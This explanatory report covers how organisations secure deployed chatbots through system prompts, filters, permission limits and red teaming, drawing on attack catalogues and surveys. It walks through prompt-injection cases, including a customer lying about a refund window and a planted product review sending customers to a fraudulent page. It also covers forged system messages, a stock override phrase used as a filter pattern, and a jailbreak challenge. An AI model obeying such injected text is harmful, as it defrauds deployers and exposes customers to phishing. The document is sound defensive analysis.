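# Why organisations secure AI deployments with filters and prompts more often than with systematic red teaming

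## What are the ways to secure a deployed language model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. A few companies, called model developers, train these models and sell access to them. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many more organisations, called deployers, buy that access and build a model into their own products, such as a support chatbot or a search tool for staff.

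Deployers can secure a language model in several ways. They can write instructions that tell the model what to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and limit what the surrounding software allows it to do. They can also red team the product, which means attacking it themselves, or paying someone else to, to find weaknesses. Instructions and filters are largely ready-made, but someone has to carry out the red teaming and repeat it when the product changes. Survey estimates of how many deployers do it vary widely.

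### One message, layer by layer

A retailer might put a support chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries and returns, look up orders and issue refunds. A customer might then log in, write that a kettle arrived cracked, and ask for a refund.

The website's login system has already established whose account this is. If the retailer has a filter, it checks the message. The retailer's software then assembles a long text for the model. The system prompt comes first and contains the retailer's standing instructions, such as to be polite, discuss only the retailer's products, and refund damaged goods within thirty days. The earlier messages in the conversation come next, along with any documents the software has retrieved as relevant, such as the returns policy and the kettle's product page. Engineers call adding retrieved documents in this way retrieval-augmented generation,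 or RAG. The customer's new message comes last.

The model then produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, which is a function in the retailer's software, such as one that looks up or refunds an order. The request is text that names the function and fills in the details. The retailer's software either runs the function or rejects the request, so the model never accesses the order database directly. The software adds the result to the model's input text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a reply, which may pass through a second filter before it is sent. A system in which a model chooses actions in this way is an agent, and that includes this simple chatbot.

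The model developer decides how the model is trained, what it refuses by default and when old versions are retired. The deployer decides almost everything else, including the system prompt, the documents and tools the model can use, the user accounts and usually the filters, though some model developers also supply filters.

A third company often sits between the website owner and the model provider. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 plugins that let website owners add a chatbot without programming one, and found them on 10,417 websites. The plugin's maker decides how the conversation reaches the model, and the website owner may never check. Many owners seem poorly equipped to do so. When the researchers visited 200 of the sites, 162 showed a chatbot, but only 125 of those chatbots worked. Thirteen of the broken ones had run out of their OpenAI quota.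 The study excluded more expensive enterprise products, so it describes the small end of the market, but many deployers are at that end and have no security team.

### Attacks on the chatbot, and the basic defences

The system prompt, the product page and the customer's message all reach the model as text. Model developers train their models to give the system prompt more authority than a user's message or a retrieved page. This helps, but models still cannot reliably separate the deployer's instructions from the other text, as Kaya and colleagues explain. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes a model act against the deployer's instructions.

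In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the injected text themselves. A customer might tell the retailer's chatbot that head office this morning extended the refund window to a year, and that it should now refund a kettle bought last winter.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text reaches the model inside something it reads while working, such as a document, a web page or a tool result. Suppose someone posts a review of a kettle on a retailer's site, with a line telling support assistants to send customers to a certain web address to "confirm" their card details. The next customer who asks about the kettle receives the attacker's message from the retailer's own chatbot. Fifteen of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied could collect a website's pages for the chatbot to draw on, and they did not distinguish the owner's text from text that strangers had posted. In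 a manual audit of randomly chosen e-commerce sites, about 13% had already exposed their chatbots to such third-party text.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get past the safety limits that the model developer set. People have often confused it with prompt injection. An older edition of OWASP's *LLM01*, an entry in a well-known list of security risks, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. When the US standards agency NIST did something similar, the programmer Simon Willison called it a misclassification in *6th January 2024* (Willison, 2024). Kaya and colleagues distinguish the terms by who is involved: a jailbreak involves only the model developer and a user who wants to defeat the developer's safeguards, while prompt injection also involves the deployer.

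This distinction determines who can test for which failures. Someone who coaxes the retailer's chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent has jailbroken it, and the model developer can test for that failure once on behalf of every customer. Someone who talks the chatbot into an undeserved refund has broken none of the model developer's rules. Only the retailer knows its refund policy, so only the retailer, or someone it briefs, can check whether the chatbot follows it.

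The system prompt is a defence of sorts, since the retailer can use it to tell the assistant to disregard customers' claims about policy. A filter is a separate check, sometimes a smaller model, that blocks or alters text entering or leaving the main model. Vendors often call it a guardrail. Deployers use a generic filter as supplied, without tuning it for their product. It might well stop abuse, card numbers and stock injection phrases, but the lie about the refund window contains none of these.

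A permission limit is a rule in ordinary code that holds no matter what text the model produces. For example, the retailer can program its refund function to reject any sum larger than the customer paid, instead of relying on the system prompt to ask the model not to exceed it. The function can also require that the order belongs to the logged-in account and that the money goes back to the original card, so a customer who deceives the model gets at most the price of one kettle. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP now advises deployers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go.

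Red teaming tests whether these defences work in a given product. It can be as informal as an engineer spending an hour trying to get past the chatbot's defences. Systematic red teaming follows a written threat model and attack list, scores the results by fixed rules, and is repeated after the system changes.

### The public catalogues of attacks

The retailer can draw its attack list from the catalogues of attacks on AI systems that several organisations publish. An attack pattern is "documented" when one of these catalogues describes it. A pattern is a class of attack, not a specific wording. For example, "instructions planted in customer-written content" is a pattern, and the kettle review is one of an unlimited number of instances, so a chatbot that withstands that review may still follow instructions planted in another.

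The best-known catalogue is the Top 10 for LLM Applications. Its publisher is OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that issues similar lists for other kinds of software. The third edition came out in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten entries in order:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
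3. excessive agency, meaning that the model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption, where heavy use runs up costs or takes the service down
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the search index behind retrieval
10. improper output handling

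Earlier editions relied on the judgment of practitioners. For 2026 the project also checked their vote against 7,714 incident records, of which 6,639 held enough detail to classify, according to the security vendor ReversingLabs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would look the same if attackers seldom tried injection or victims seldom noticed it. Incident records alone cannot show which explanation is correct, or how common a publicly described attack is.

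OWASP released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors by its own count (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of the entries to a real case. For agent goal hijack, the first entry, the case is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. For tool misuse, it is an incident with Amazon's Q assistant. The remaining entries cover abuse of identity and privileges, the agent's supply chain, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust and rogue agents. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10*, by the software vendor Respan, the older list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agent list takes over once the model has tools, memory and downstream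 consequences. OWASP advises reading both lists, and the retailer's chatbot needs both.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, which is much longer and follows the stages of an attack. Its "tactics" are an attacker's goals at each stage, and its "techniques" are ways of achieving them. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* puts the May 2026 release at roughly 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques, across 16 tactics. EC-Council, a training body, also counts 57 case studies and 35 mitigations in ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) sorts techniques by the evidence behind them, as feasible, demonstrated or realized, where "realized" means that an attacker has used the technique in a real incident. A deployer with little time could reasonably start with the realized techniques.

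ATLAS is also growing quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it has moved to monthly releases, and that one phase of work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, which expanded its coverage of agents. The same project wrote scripts that imitate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with a choice of models, and planned to release the code publicly. These scripts would give the retailer something fairly close to a ready-made test.

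NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines terms more than it lists steps to take. It covers older predictive systems as well as language models, and groups attacks on generative AI by what the attacker violates: availability, integrity, privacy, limits on misuse, or the supply chain. One technique can fall into several groups. Indirect prompt injection falls under availability, integrity and privacy, because a planted review could stall the retailer's chatbot, make it give false answers or make it leak an address. The guidance is voluntary and deliberately does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.

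The catalogues overlap a good deal, and OWASP (2026) has expanded the mappings from its language-model list to the other three. The top three entries of that list apply to the chatbot like this:

| OWASP entry | What it could look like at the retailer | Related entries in other catalogues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (LLM01) | A planted review makes the chatbot send customers to a fraudulent page | ATLAS: indirect prompt injection. NIST: indirect prompt injection. OWASP agent list: agent goal hijack |
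| Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) | The lookup tool accepts any order number, so a customer can get a stranger's address | ATLAS: exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation. NIST: compromising connected resources |
| Excessive agency (LLM03) | The refund tool accepts any amount, and no person has to approve it | ATLAS: AI agent tool invocation. OWASP agent list: tool misuse |

Two of the three failures depend on the retailer's own code. Nobody could discover them by studying the model.

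### Four activities that share a name

A company that says it "red-teams its AI" or "tests its AI for security" may mean any of four activities, and survey questions often don't distinguish between them.

**Testing a model's general safety.** The model developer, or an outside evaluator such as a government institute, tests the model apart from any particular product. They check, for instance, whether it will help with weapons or how easily jailbreaks succeed. The retailer should read the results before choosing a model, but they contain nothing about its order database.

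**Testing one deployment.** This kind of test targets the chatbot as customers use it, with its system prompt, documents, tools, filters and accounts in place. All three rows of the table require it. It is the only one of the four that shows whether the retailer's chatbot, as configured, resists documented attacks on language-model applications.

**Penetration testing** covers the software around the model. Many companies already hire people to break into their login pages, servers and payment systems, but these testers may never try unusual prompts on the chatbot. Still, penetration testing overlaps with deployment testing. In the plugin study, eight of the 17 plugins, in use on about 8,000 websites, sent the conversation history from the visitor's browser with each request and did not check whether anyone had altered it. A visitor could forge earlier messages, including system messages,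 and Kaya and colleagues found that this made unintended behaviour three to eight times easier to elicit. A conventional tester would recognise the missing check, but seeing why it matters takes some knowledge of how models treat system messages.

**Using AI to attack other systems.** Security firms now use language models to find flaws in networks and ordinary software, and some also sell this as AI red teaming. Here the AI is the attacker, and the target can be anything. MITRE catalogues the two subjects separately. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, while the older ATT&CK covers intrusions into conventional ones. ATT&CK's October 2026 release lists 227 techniques for enterprise networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). A retailer could run an AI-driven scanner against its web servers every night and still not know whether its chatbot will refund purchases that were never made.

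## What do organisations do to secure their AI deployments today?

Most British businesses that use AI or are considering it have no security practices for it. The research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. Of these businesses, 21% had adopted AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Across these three groups, only 24% had any security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI. Another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

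That 24% is a share of a group that includes firms still considering AI, which have little to secure. Twenty-four per cent of 31% is about 7% of all businesses, and even if all of these had already adopted AI, they would make up only about a third of adopters.

The survey also covers far more than deployers. An "AI tool" could be a chatbot subscription that an office manager uses to draft letters, and a "practice" could be a memo telling staff not to paste customer records into it. More than half of the businesses surveyed had fewer than ten employees. Large businesses were more likely to have adopted AI (45%) and are well ahead on ordinary security. For example, 90% of them require two-factor authentication, compared with 47% of businesses overall. The 24% therefore probably understates what large deployers do.

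The same survey suggests that businesses prefer installing defences to testing them with attacks in cyber security generally. Although 81% had up-to-date malware protection and 74% had network firewalls, only 13% had carried out a penetration test in the past year. Asked how much security mattered when they bought software, 38% said it was not a major concern because they bought from established companies. These businesses will probably view a model from OpenAI or Google the same way. About half of businesses (48%) use an outside company for their cyber security, so that company may decide how to protect a chatbot.

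### Tools made for other kinds of software

Larger organisations defend their AI systems mostly with tools they already had. In 2026, security specialists Sounil Yu and Lenny Zeltser asked security professionals how their organisations secure AI, and over 300 replied. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, reports that respondents relied most often on their existing general-purpose security tools and processes. Features that AI and cloud providers build into their services came second, controls built in-house came third, and products made specifically for AI security came last.

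Zeltser publicly invited security leaders to fill in a five-minute questionnaire, partly to improve a framework that the two had written, so the respondents were volunteers. People who volunteer are presumably more interested in AI security than most of their colleagues, and more likely to have bought a product for it. If anything, that makes the finding that AI-specific products came last more convincing.

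A more serious problem is that the ranking combines very different types of "AI asset", and the type that survey respondents most often had was code written by AI. Ordinary code scanners are a sensible way to check that code too, so some of the lead for general-purpose tools may have nothing to do with chatbots.

The results for agents are closer to the retailer's situation. Three assets were the least likely to have controls of their own:

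- the orchestration layer, which is the software that connects the model to its tools and data
- the runtime data, meaning the prompts, retrieved documents and memory that pass through the agent
- the agent's identity, meaning the credentials it acts with

A planted product review would reach the retailer's chatbot as runtime data. When Zeltser and Yu asked people what worried them most, the most common answers were runtime data and agent identities, which were also among the assets least likely to have dedicated controls. Many organisations may have extended their existing tools to cover agents, but Zeltser doubts that those tools are adequate yet for these three assets.

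Pentera (2026), a company that sells automated penetration testing, paid for a survey that gives percentages. A research firm called Global Surveyz ran it in December 2025. It recruited 300 security executives through a business research panel, all of them in the United States, at C-level or vice-president level, and at companies with at least 3,000 employees. The questionnaire took about eight minutes. One question asked whether the company had specific technical controls to defend its AI systems, and respondents could choose more than one answer:

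| Answer | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| We use existing tools that are not specific to AI | 75% |
| We are evaluating tools for AI security | 64% |
| We have no technical security controls for AI | 33% |
| We have dedicated tools for protecting AI | 11% |

The first and third answers contradict each other, but they add up to 108%, so at least 8% of the executives must have chosen both. Most likely, some of them read "no technical controls for AI" as "none made for AI", which is a reasonable description of a company that has only a firewall. The 33% is therefore unreliable as a count of companies with nothing in place.

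Two-thirds of the executives told Pentera that they had limited visibility into which AI systems their company was using. They could describe the tools they had bought, but they probably didn't know whether those tools covered every chatbot that a marketing team had set up. Most of the companies (82%) had AI only in certain teams or business units.

Pentera sells testing, so it has an interest in finding that companies are poorly defended. But its result matches the order that Yu and Zeltser found among people they recruited very differently. The 64% who were evaluating AI security tools may well change these results in the next year or two, although "evaluating" can mean anything from a sales call to a signed trial.

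### What the existing tools do for a chatbot

General-purpose tools are of some use here. Suppose the retailer's security team already runs several. A web application firewall inspects requests to the website and blocks any that resemble known attacks, such as database commands typed into a search box. Endpoint software checks servers and staff computers for malware. A cloud scanner checks for storage that anyone on the internet can read and accounts with more permissions than they need. A tool that monitors programming interfaces may detect one customer requesting hundreds of other people's orders.

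Each of these tools could prevent a real loss. If the chatbot's lookup function accepts any order number, it has an ordinary access-control flaw, and the last of these tools might catch someone exploiting it. The cloud scanner might find that the key the retailer's software uses to access the model was left in a file where an intruder could copy it.

But the customer who lies about the refund window has logged in properly and typed a polite English sentence into the right box. The sentence contains no malware or database command, so the firewall has nothing to match it against. The retailer's own software then requests the refund.

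Data-loss prevention tools have a similar weakness. They look for confidential material leaving a company, usually by matching patterns such as card numbers or marked phrases. Netskope (2026), which sells data protection for cloud services, argues that AI is making older versions powerless, because they match patterns while AI "transforms meaning". If a chatbot summarises a confidential price list in its own words, the summary may contain none of the patterns the tool looks for.

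Netskope also reports that 73% of surveyed organisations had deployed AI tools, while only 7% had governance that enforced security policy in real time. It calls the difference a 66-point deficit, but this compares a broad measure with a strict one. A company with a single AI writing assistant counts towards the 73%, but it would need live enforcement to count towards the 7%. The low figure is still informative because filters are supposed to block bad requests as they happen.

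Security staff seem aware that their tools may not be enough. Only 1% of the executives Pentera surveyed called themselves very confident about defending their AI systems, and 78% chose "somewhat confident". *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025), a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Google paid for, also describes most organisations as uncertain about their ability to secure AI.

### Filters that nobody has switched on

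Cloud security companies can see how their customers have actually set up their systems, whereas surveys record what people believe about their systems. Orca Security sells a tool that scans companies' cloud accounts. Its *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) uses data from more than 1,200 organisations, collected only from live systems in the second quarter of 2026.

Amazon Bedrock is a service through which companies can use models from several developers. It comes with filters, called Guardrails, which the deployer has to configure. Of the organisations using Bedrock, 57.1% had not configured them.

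This is the best available evidence on how often deployers use their platform's built-in filters, but it is much weaker than it looks. Orca counts 786 Bedrock agents and says the average organisation using Bedrock runs roughly 15, which implies only about fifty organisations. If that is the base for the 57.1%, chance alone could move the figure by more than ten points in either direction.

It also counts only Amazon's filters. A deployer could skip Guardrails and send every message through another supplier's filter or one its own engineers wrote. The Bedrock figure also doesn't cover Microsoft's Azure service, which runs all ten of the most common language and search models in Orca's data. The figure could also overstate how much companies filter, since a company could configure a guardrail and then apply it to only one of its five chatbots.

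Orca describes the 57% inconsistently. It says in one place that they have no guardrails configured and in another that they "run agents without guardrails", though a company can use Bedrock without running an agent. The foreword goes further, saying that more than half of the organisations building with AI have deployed agent frameworks without guardrails. That seems to merge the Bedrock figure with a separate finding that 56.2% of AI adopters had installed an agent framework, which is a software kit for building agents. Neither figure shows how many of the framework users had filters.

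Some guardrails may be missing because large companies often split their work between many Amazon accounts, and each account had to be configured by hand. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), a central security team can now enforce guardrails across all of them. Amazon announced this on 3 April 2026, in the first week of the quarter in which Orca collected its data. Few customers can have adopted it in time, so a later count of missing guardrails might be lower.

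Even so, the pattern extends well beyond filters. Orca found that 94% of Azure OpenAI deployments still used fixed keys, although Microsoft offers a safer option in which the cloud platform manages the credentials. Nearly three in ten AI adopters had left at least one AI key or secret in an insecure place. Orca also reports that 80% of the organisations using SageMaker, Amazon's service for building machine-learning models, kept all five of its insecure default settings. The 80% figure is hard to believe because Orca's own breakdown puts one of those defaults at 47.9%. Perhaps one figure counts organisations and the other counts individual machines. The other figures still suggest that many deployers don't use protections that they have to turn on themselves.

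### Instructions to the model

Nearly every deployment has a system prompt, because the model needs instructions for its task. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* gives some idea of how much deployers write. In March 2026, Datadog, which sells software for monitoring applications, examined the text that its customers' applications were sending to language models. System prompts made up 69% of that text, and the rest included user messages and retrieved documents.

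The 69% figure is an estimate, because Datadog approximated tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, by dividing the number of characters by four. Its customers also use cloud services more than most companies do. The software resends the system prompt each time it calls the model, so a long prompt in a busy agent quickly adds many tokens to the total. The figure measures the volume of text and is a poor indicator of how much effort went into writing it.

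It is even weaker evidence about security, because what Datadog counts as system prompts includes general instructions and tool descriptions as well as policies. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a large study of system prompts, looked at 4,725 lines containing emphatic words such as "never" or "critical". The largest group, 639 lines, was about how the model should use its tools. Only 76 were about the model protecting itself or keeping its instructions secret, and 56 were about harmful content. Deployers rely heavily on system prompts to make a product work, and some also add a few lines about security.

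### Approval by a person

One survey casts some doubt on the idea that filters and prompts are the main defence. In March and April 2026, Georgian, a firm that invests in software companies, worked with the research company NewtonX to ask 252 technical decision makers at companies that sell software to other businesses which AI guardrails they had in place. Georgian's *The Governance Gap* (2026) uses "guardrail" for almost any limit on an AI system, not just a filter. The right-hand column below shows what each guardrail could mean for the retailer's chatbot.

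| Guardrail | Share with it | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval gates | 75% | An employee confirms each refund before the software pays it |
| Sandboxed environments | 56% | The chatbot runs in isolation from the retailer's other systems |
| Role-based constraints | 48% | The chatbot can look up orders but cannot change prices |
| Monitoring and audit logs | 46% | The software records every tool request, so staff can trace a bad refund |
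| Safe-action or allow lists | 40% | The software runs only the functions on an approved list |
| Policy-as-code enforcement | 29% | Code rejects any refund larger than the purchase price |
| None | 6% | The chatbot's requests go through unchecked |

Most of these are permission limits or similar measures, which fits the respondents' concerns. When asked for their greatest concern about agents, 32% chose excessive permissions and 28% chose prompt injection, while no other threat reached 15%.

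The popularity of human approval should be interpreted with care, though, because Georgian notes that these companies have moved fastest in research and development, especially with agents that write code. Many software teams already have a programmer read code before accepting it, and doing the same with an agent's code is a human approval gate. The retailer, however, bought its support chatbot so that employees would not have to handle every request, and an employee who has to approve four hundred refunds a day will probably stop reading them closely. Approval gates also usually cover actions and not replies, so if a planted review makes the chatbot send a customer to a fraudulent web page, there is no refund for anyone to approve.

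The 75% figure shows that many companies have a safeguard other than a filter against damage the model could do. It doesn't show that human approval is more common than filters or system prompts, because the published answers include neither.

Different definitions of "guardrail" also explain an apparent conflict between two figures. Only 6% of Georgian's respondents had no guardrails, against 57.1% of the Bedrock users in Orca's data. Georgian counted a person clicking "approve" as a guardrail, while Orca counted only one company's filter, so both figures could be accurate for the same group of deployers. Pentera's 33% without "technical controls" is a third measure, since an approval step is not obviously technical. A figure for AI "without guardrails" could refer to any of these measures, so it is worth checking which one before quoting it.

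### Are filters and prompts the main defence?

The premise is partly right, in that organisations secure AI mainly with generic tools, from firewalls to cloud scanners, as well as any filters. Pentera's executives and Yu and Zeltser's volunteers agree on this, and the UK figures suggest that many smaller firms have not done even this much.

The evidence that organisations use filters is much weaker. Provider-supplied features came second in Yu and Zeltser's ranking, but that category includes access controls and logging as well as filters. In the only direct measurement, from Bedrock, the supplied filter was missing in most cases. None of these figures establishes that filters are common across the whole market, though they may be, particularly where platforms apply them by default.

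System prompts are more common than systematic red teaming, but this doesn't mean much, because almost all deployers write one and would do so even if nobody had ever attacked a chatbot. The important questions are how many deployers include security rules in their system prompts and whether those rules work.

None of these surveys offered filters, system prompts, permission limits and conventional tools as answers to the same question, so we can't rank the four. The results also depend heavily on who answered. A software company in Georgian's sample may have sandboxes and an approval step. A large American enterprise in Pentera's sample has its existing security tools and is looking at products for AI. A small British firm that adds a chatbot to its website may have only a system prompt and whatever protections the supplier left switched on.

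## What can a filter catch, and what does it miss?

A filter can match text against a list of rules, score it with a small model trained for the purpose, or query a second language model about it.

A rule-based filter looks for particular words and patterns, such as sixteen-digit card numbers or the phrase "ignore your previous instructions". It runs in ordinary code, takes a tiny fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, and anyone can read the rules to see why it stopped a message. Rules work well for card numbers, which have a fixed form, but a list of phrases misses most rewordings of an injected instruction. It can also stop a customer who innocently writes "ignore my previous message, I've found the receipt".

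A trained classifier is a small language model that produces a score instead of a reply. Its developer collects thousands of texts, labels each one harmful or harmless, and adjusts the model until its scores match the labels. The classifier then gives each new message a score between 0 and 1, and the software stops the message if the score is above a threshold, often 0.5. A lower threshold stops more attacks, but also more harmless messages. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags.

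A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the text along with a written question. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) built one by giving a model the user's request and the result of one tool call, then asking whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The score was based on the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the answer.

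A deployer can give a judge a new task by rewriting its prompt, but the judge's performance depends heavily on the wording. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares four versions of a judge's prompt on the same 10,054 texts. Detection rates for indirect injections ranged from 11%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false-alarm rate of 18.9%.

Judges are also slower than classifiers and usually more expensive. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells filters, compared 33 filters from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. In their tests for harmful content, the typical classifier was about five times as fast as the typical judge. The open classifier Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds to check a chatbot's reply and cost about 9 cents per thousand replies, while GPT-5.2, used as a judge, took 1.12 seconds and cost 95 cents. A retailer whose chatbot sends 100,000 replies a day would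 pay about $9 a day for Qwen3Guard or $95 for GPT-5.2. The delay may matter more than the money. If the chatbot makes five tool calls before it answers and GPT-5.2 checks each result, the customer waits more than five extra seconds.

The retailer can put any of these filters at several points in the chatbot's work:

| Where the filter sits | What it checks | What it might stop | What it can't establish |
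|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message | Abuse, stock injection phrases | Whether a product review contains planted instructions |
| Retrieved text and tool results | Product pages, reviews, order records | The planted kettle review | Whether the customer is lying |
| Tool call | The function the model has requested, and the details | A £4,000 refund for a kettle | How the customer talked the model into it |
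| Output | The chatbot's reply | A card number, a link to an unknown website | Whether the software has already paid a refund |

The retailer can fill some of these gaps by giving the filter more context, such as the whole conversation, though longer texts take longer to check.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose the retailer's chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 20 are hostile. Its filter catches 95% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore stops 19 of the 20 attacks but also flags about 1,000 harmless messages, so just under 2% of its alarms are real.

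This happens because harmless messages outnumber hostile ones by about 5,000 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless messages produces far more alarms than the attacks do. The share of messages that are hostile is called the base rate. If the retailer received 2,000 hostile messages a day, the same filter would produce about 1,900 real alarms and 980 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be real.

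A 1% false-alarm rate is realistic for common filters. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured 0.1% for Meta's Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service on one set of harmless prompts. On a day with about 100,000 harmless prompts and 20 attacks, a filter with the lowest of those rates would raise about 100 false alarms. If it caught 19 of the attacks, about 16% of its alarms would be real. With a 2.2% false-alarm rate and the same number of attacks caught, less than 1% of its alarms would be real.

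The harm from false alarms depends on what the retailer does with a flagged message. If the software blocks it, about a thousand ordinary messages a day get a refusal. If an employee reviews each one for a minute, the retailer pays for nearly 17 hours of work a day to find 19 attacks. A milder response reduces the harm. Anthropic sends most requests blocked by the filters on its Claude Fable models to a less capable model, which answers instead. The retailer could let the chatbot keep answering questions after an alarm, but have an employee handle any refund.

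False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because one task can involve many tool results, and a single false alarm can stop the whole task. Liu ran a widely used open classifier, ProtectAI v2, on harmless tool results from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. It flagged 30% of the results, and 69% of the tasks contained at least one flagged result. Another classifier, PIGuard, gave the highest possible score to a message whose full text was "Password updated."

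### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A customer whose message the filter blocks can try again. If each try has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 tries passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A filter that stops 95% of attacks therefore offers much less protection against someone who keeps trying than against someone who tries once. A message that passes the filter may still not lead to a refund, because the model may refuse or the refund function may reject the request.

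Real tries aren't independent, however, which can raise or lower an attacker's chance of getting through. A classifier normally gives identical text the same score, so an attacker who resends a rejected message 50 times will be rejected each time. Suppose 5% of attackers have a message that always passes, and the other 95% never find one. The average chance per try is still 5%, but the average chance of getting through in 50 tries is also 5%, rather than the 92% it would be if the tries were independent.

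An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. Once a message works, the attacker can reuse it or post it online, and anyone who copies it has a high chance of getting past the filter on the first try.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge in February 2025 in which 339 people tried to get past the company's filters and obtain answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Over more than 300,000 chats, nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, then four participants did in the last two. If every try had been an independent draw, the successes would probably have been more spread out. The late cluster suggests that people were learning, although working through eight levels also takes time, however skilled the participant.

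Anthropic made the challenge easier than a real attack by using an automated grader to show participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and by leaving the filters unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters. The retailer could do this too, because its customers are logged in. Few honest customers will set off ten alarms in an afternoon, so repeated alarms from one account are much better evidence of an attack than a single alarm.

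Monitoring accounts doesn't help much against a planted review. The attacker writes the review once, and it gets another chance to work each time a customer asks about the kettle. The alarms then flag those innocent customers' accounts.

### Why a generic filter can't apply the retailer's rules

Developers of generic filters have to choose harms that nearly all their customers want to stop. Waibl and colleagues reviewed the existing lists of such harms and settled on 11 categories:

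- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber attacks
- harm to minors
- harmful manipulation
- hate speech
- illegal activities
- integrity and quality
- physical harm
- privacy
- self-harm
- sexual content

An undeserved refund for a kettle doesn't fit neatly into any of these. It may count as fraud, and therefore as illegal, but nothing in the customer's message about the longer refund window shows that. If head office did extend the window this morning, the message is true and the customer should get the money. An honest message and a dishonest one can be identical, and the fact that distinguishes them is in the retailer's own records, so a filter can't learn it from other companies' messages, however many it is trained on.

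The retailer could write its refund policy into a judge's question. This might work quite well, but the filter would no longer be generic. Someone at the retailer would have to write the question, collect examples of honest and dishonest requests, measure both kinds of error, and repeat the work when the policy changed. The judge would also need the purchase date, and once the software has looked that up, a line of ordinary code can compare it with the policy more reliably than a language model.

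Liu's results show that a judge may interpret its question narrowly. One judge, asked about unwanted actions, caught 61% and 69% of the injections in two groups of attacks involving code. It caught only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question, for example by making it reply in a different format. Liu tried only one wording, so a broader question might have caught more of these injections, probably with more false alarms.

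Filters can struggle with specialised text even when they are looking for the right thing. Contracts, for example, contain many sentences that tell someone what to do, and some of these override other instructions. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested off-the-shelf injection filters on contract review and found clear limitations on both a private and a public collection of contracts.

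In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Sander Schulhoff argues that the guardrails companies buy don't work, but allows that a very specific one, such as a filter that stops a chatbot discussing competitors, may have some use. Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, a large prompt injection competition, and sells red teaming and training, so he has a commercial interest in the matter.

### How filters perform in independent tests

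Filters recognise plainly harmful content well. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, the best classifiers and judges caught 93% to 96% of harmful requests and replies, mostly with false-alarm rates below 1%. The tests did not include borderline cases, so a filter would probably make more mistakes on real traffic.

The results for jailbreaks were much worse. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 95% of them but also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. The researchers had reworded innocent requests in the style of a jailbreak, to test whether filters respond to harmful intent or just to strange wording. Few of the retailer's customers write that way, and it might be happy to block those who do, so its false-alarm rate would almost certainly be much lower.

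The same researchers found that PIGuard caught 92% of the prompt injections in two public collections, with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Lakera Guard caught 96%, but its false-alarm rate was 14%. No judge caught more than 69%, but the judges' instructions were about harm and didn't mention injection.

Liu's tests show why it could be a mistake for a retailer to choose PIGuard on those results alone. They covered 15 classifiers and two judges on three sets of material. BIPIA contains emails, tables and code with planted instructions, AgentDojo provides the simulated office, travel and banking tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu planted instructions in τ-bench's product names. A seller could write such names on a real marketplace, so this test is close to the planted kettle review.

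The table gives results for five of the classifiers. For the detection columns, Liu set each filter's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless texts. The last column shows false alarms at each filter's default threshold.

| Filter | Caught in BIPIA | Caught in AgentDojo | Caught in τ-bench | False alarms in τ-bench, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95% | 2% | 53% | 11% |
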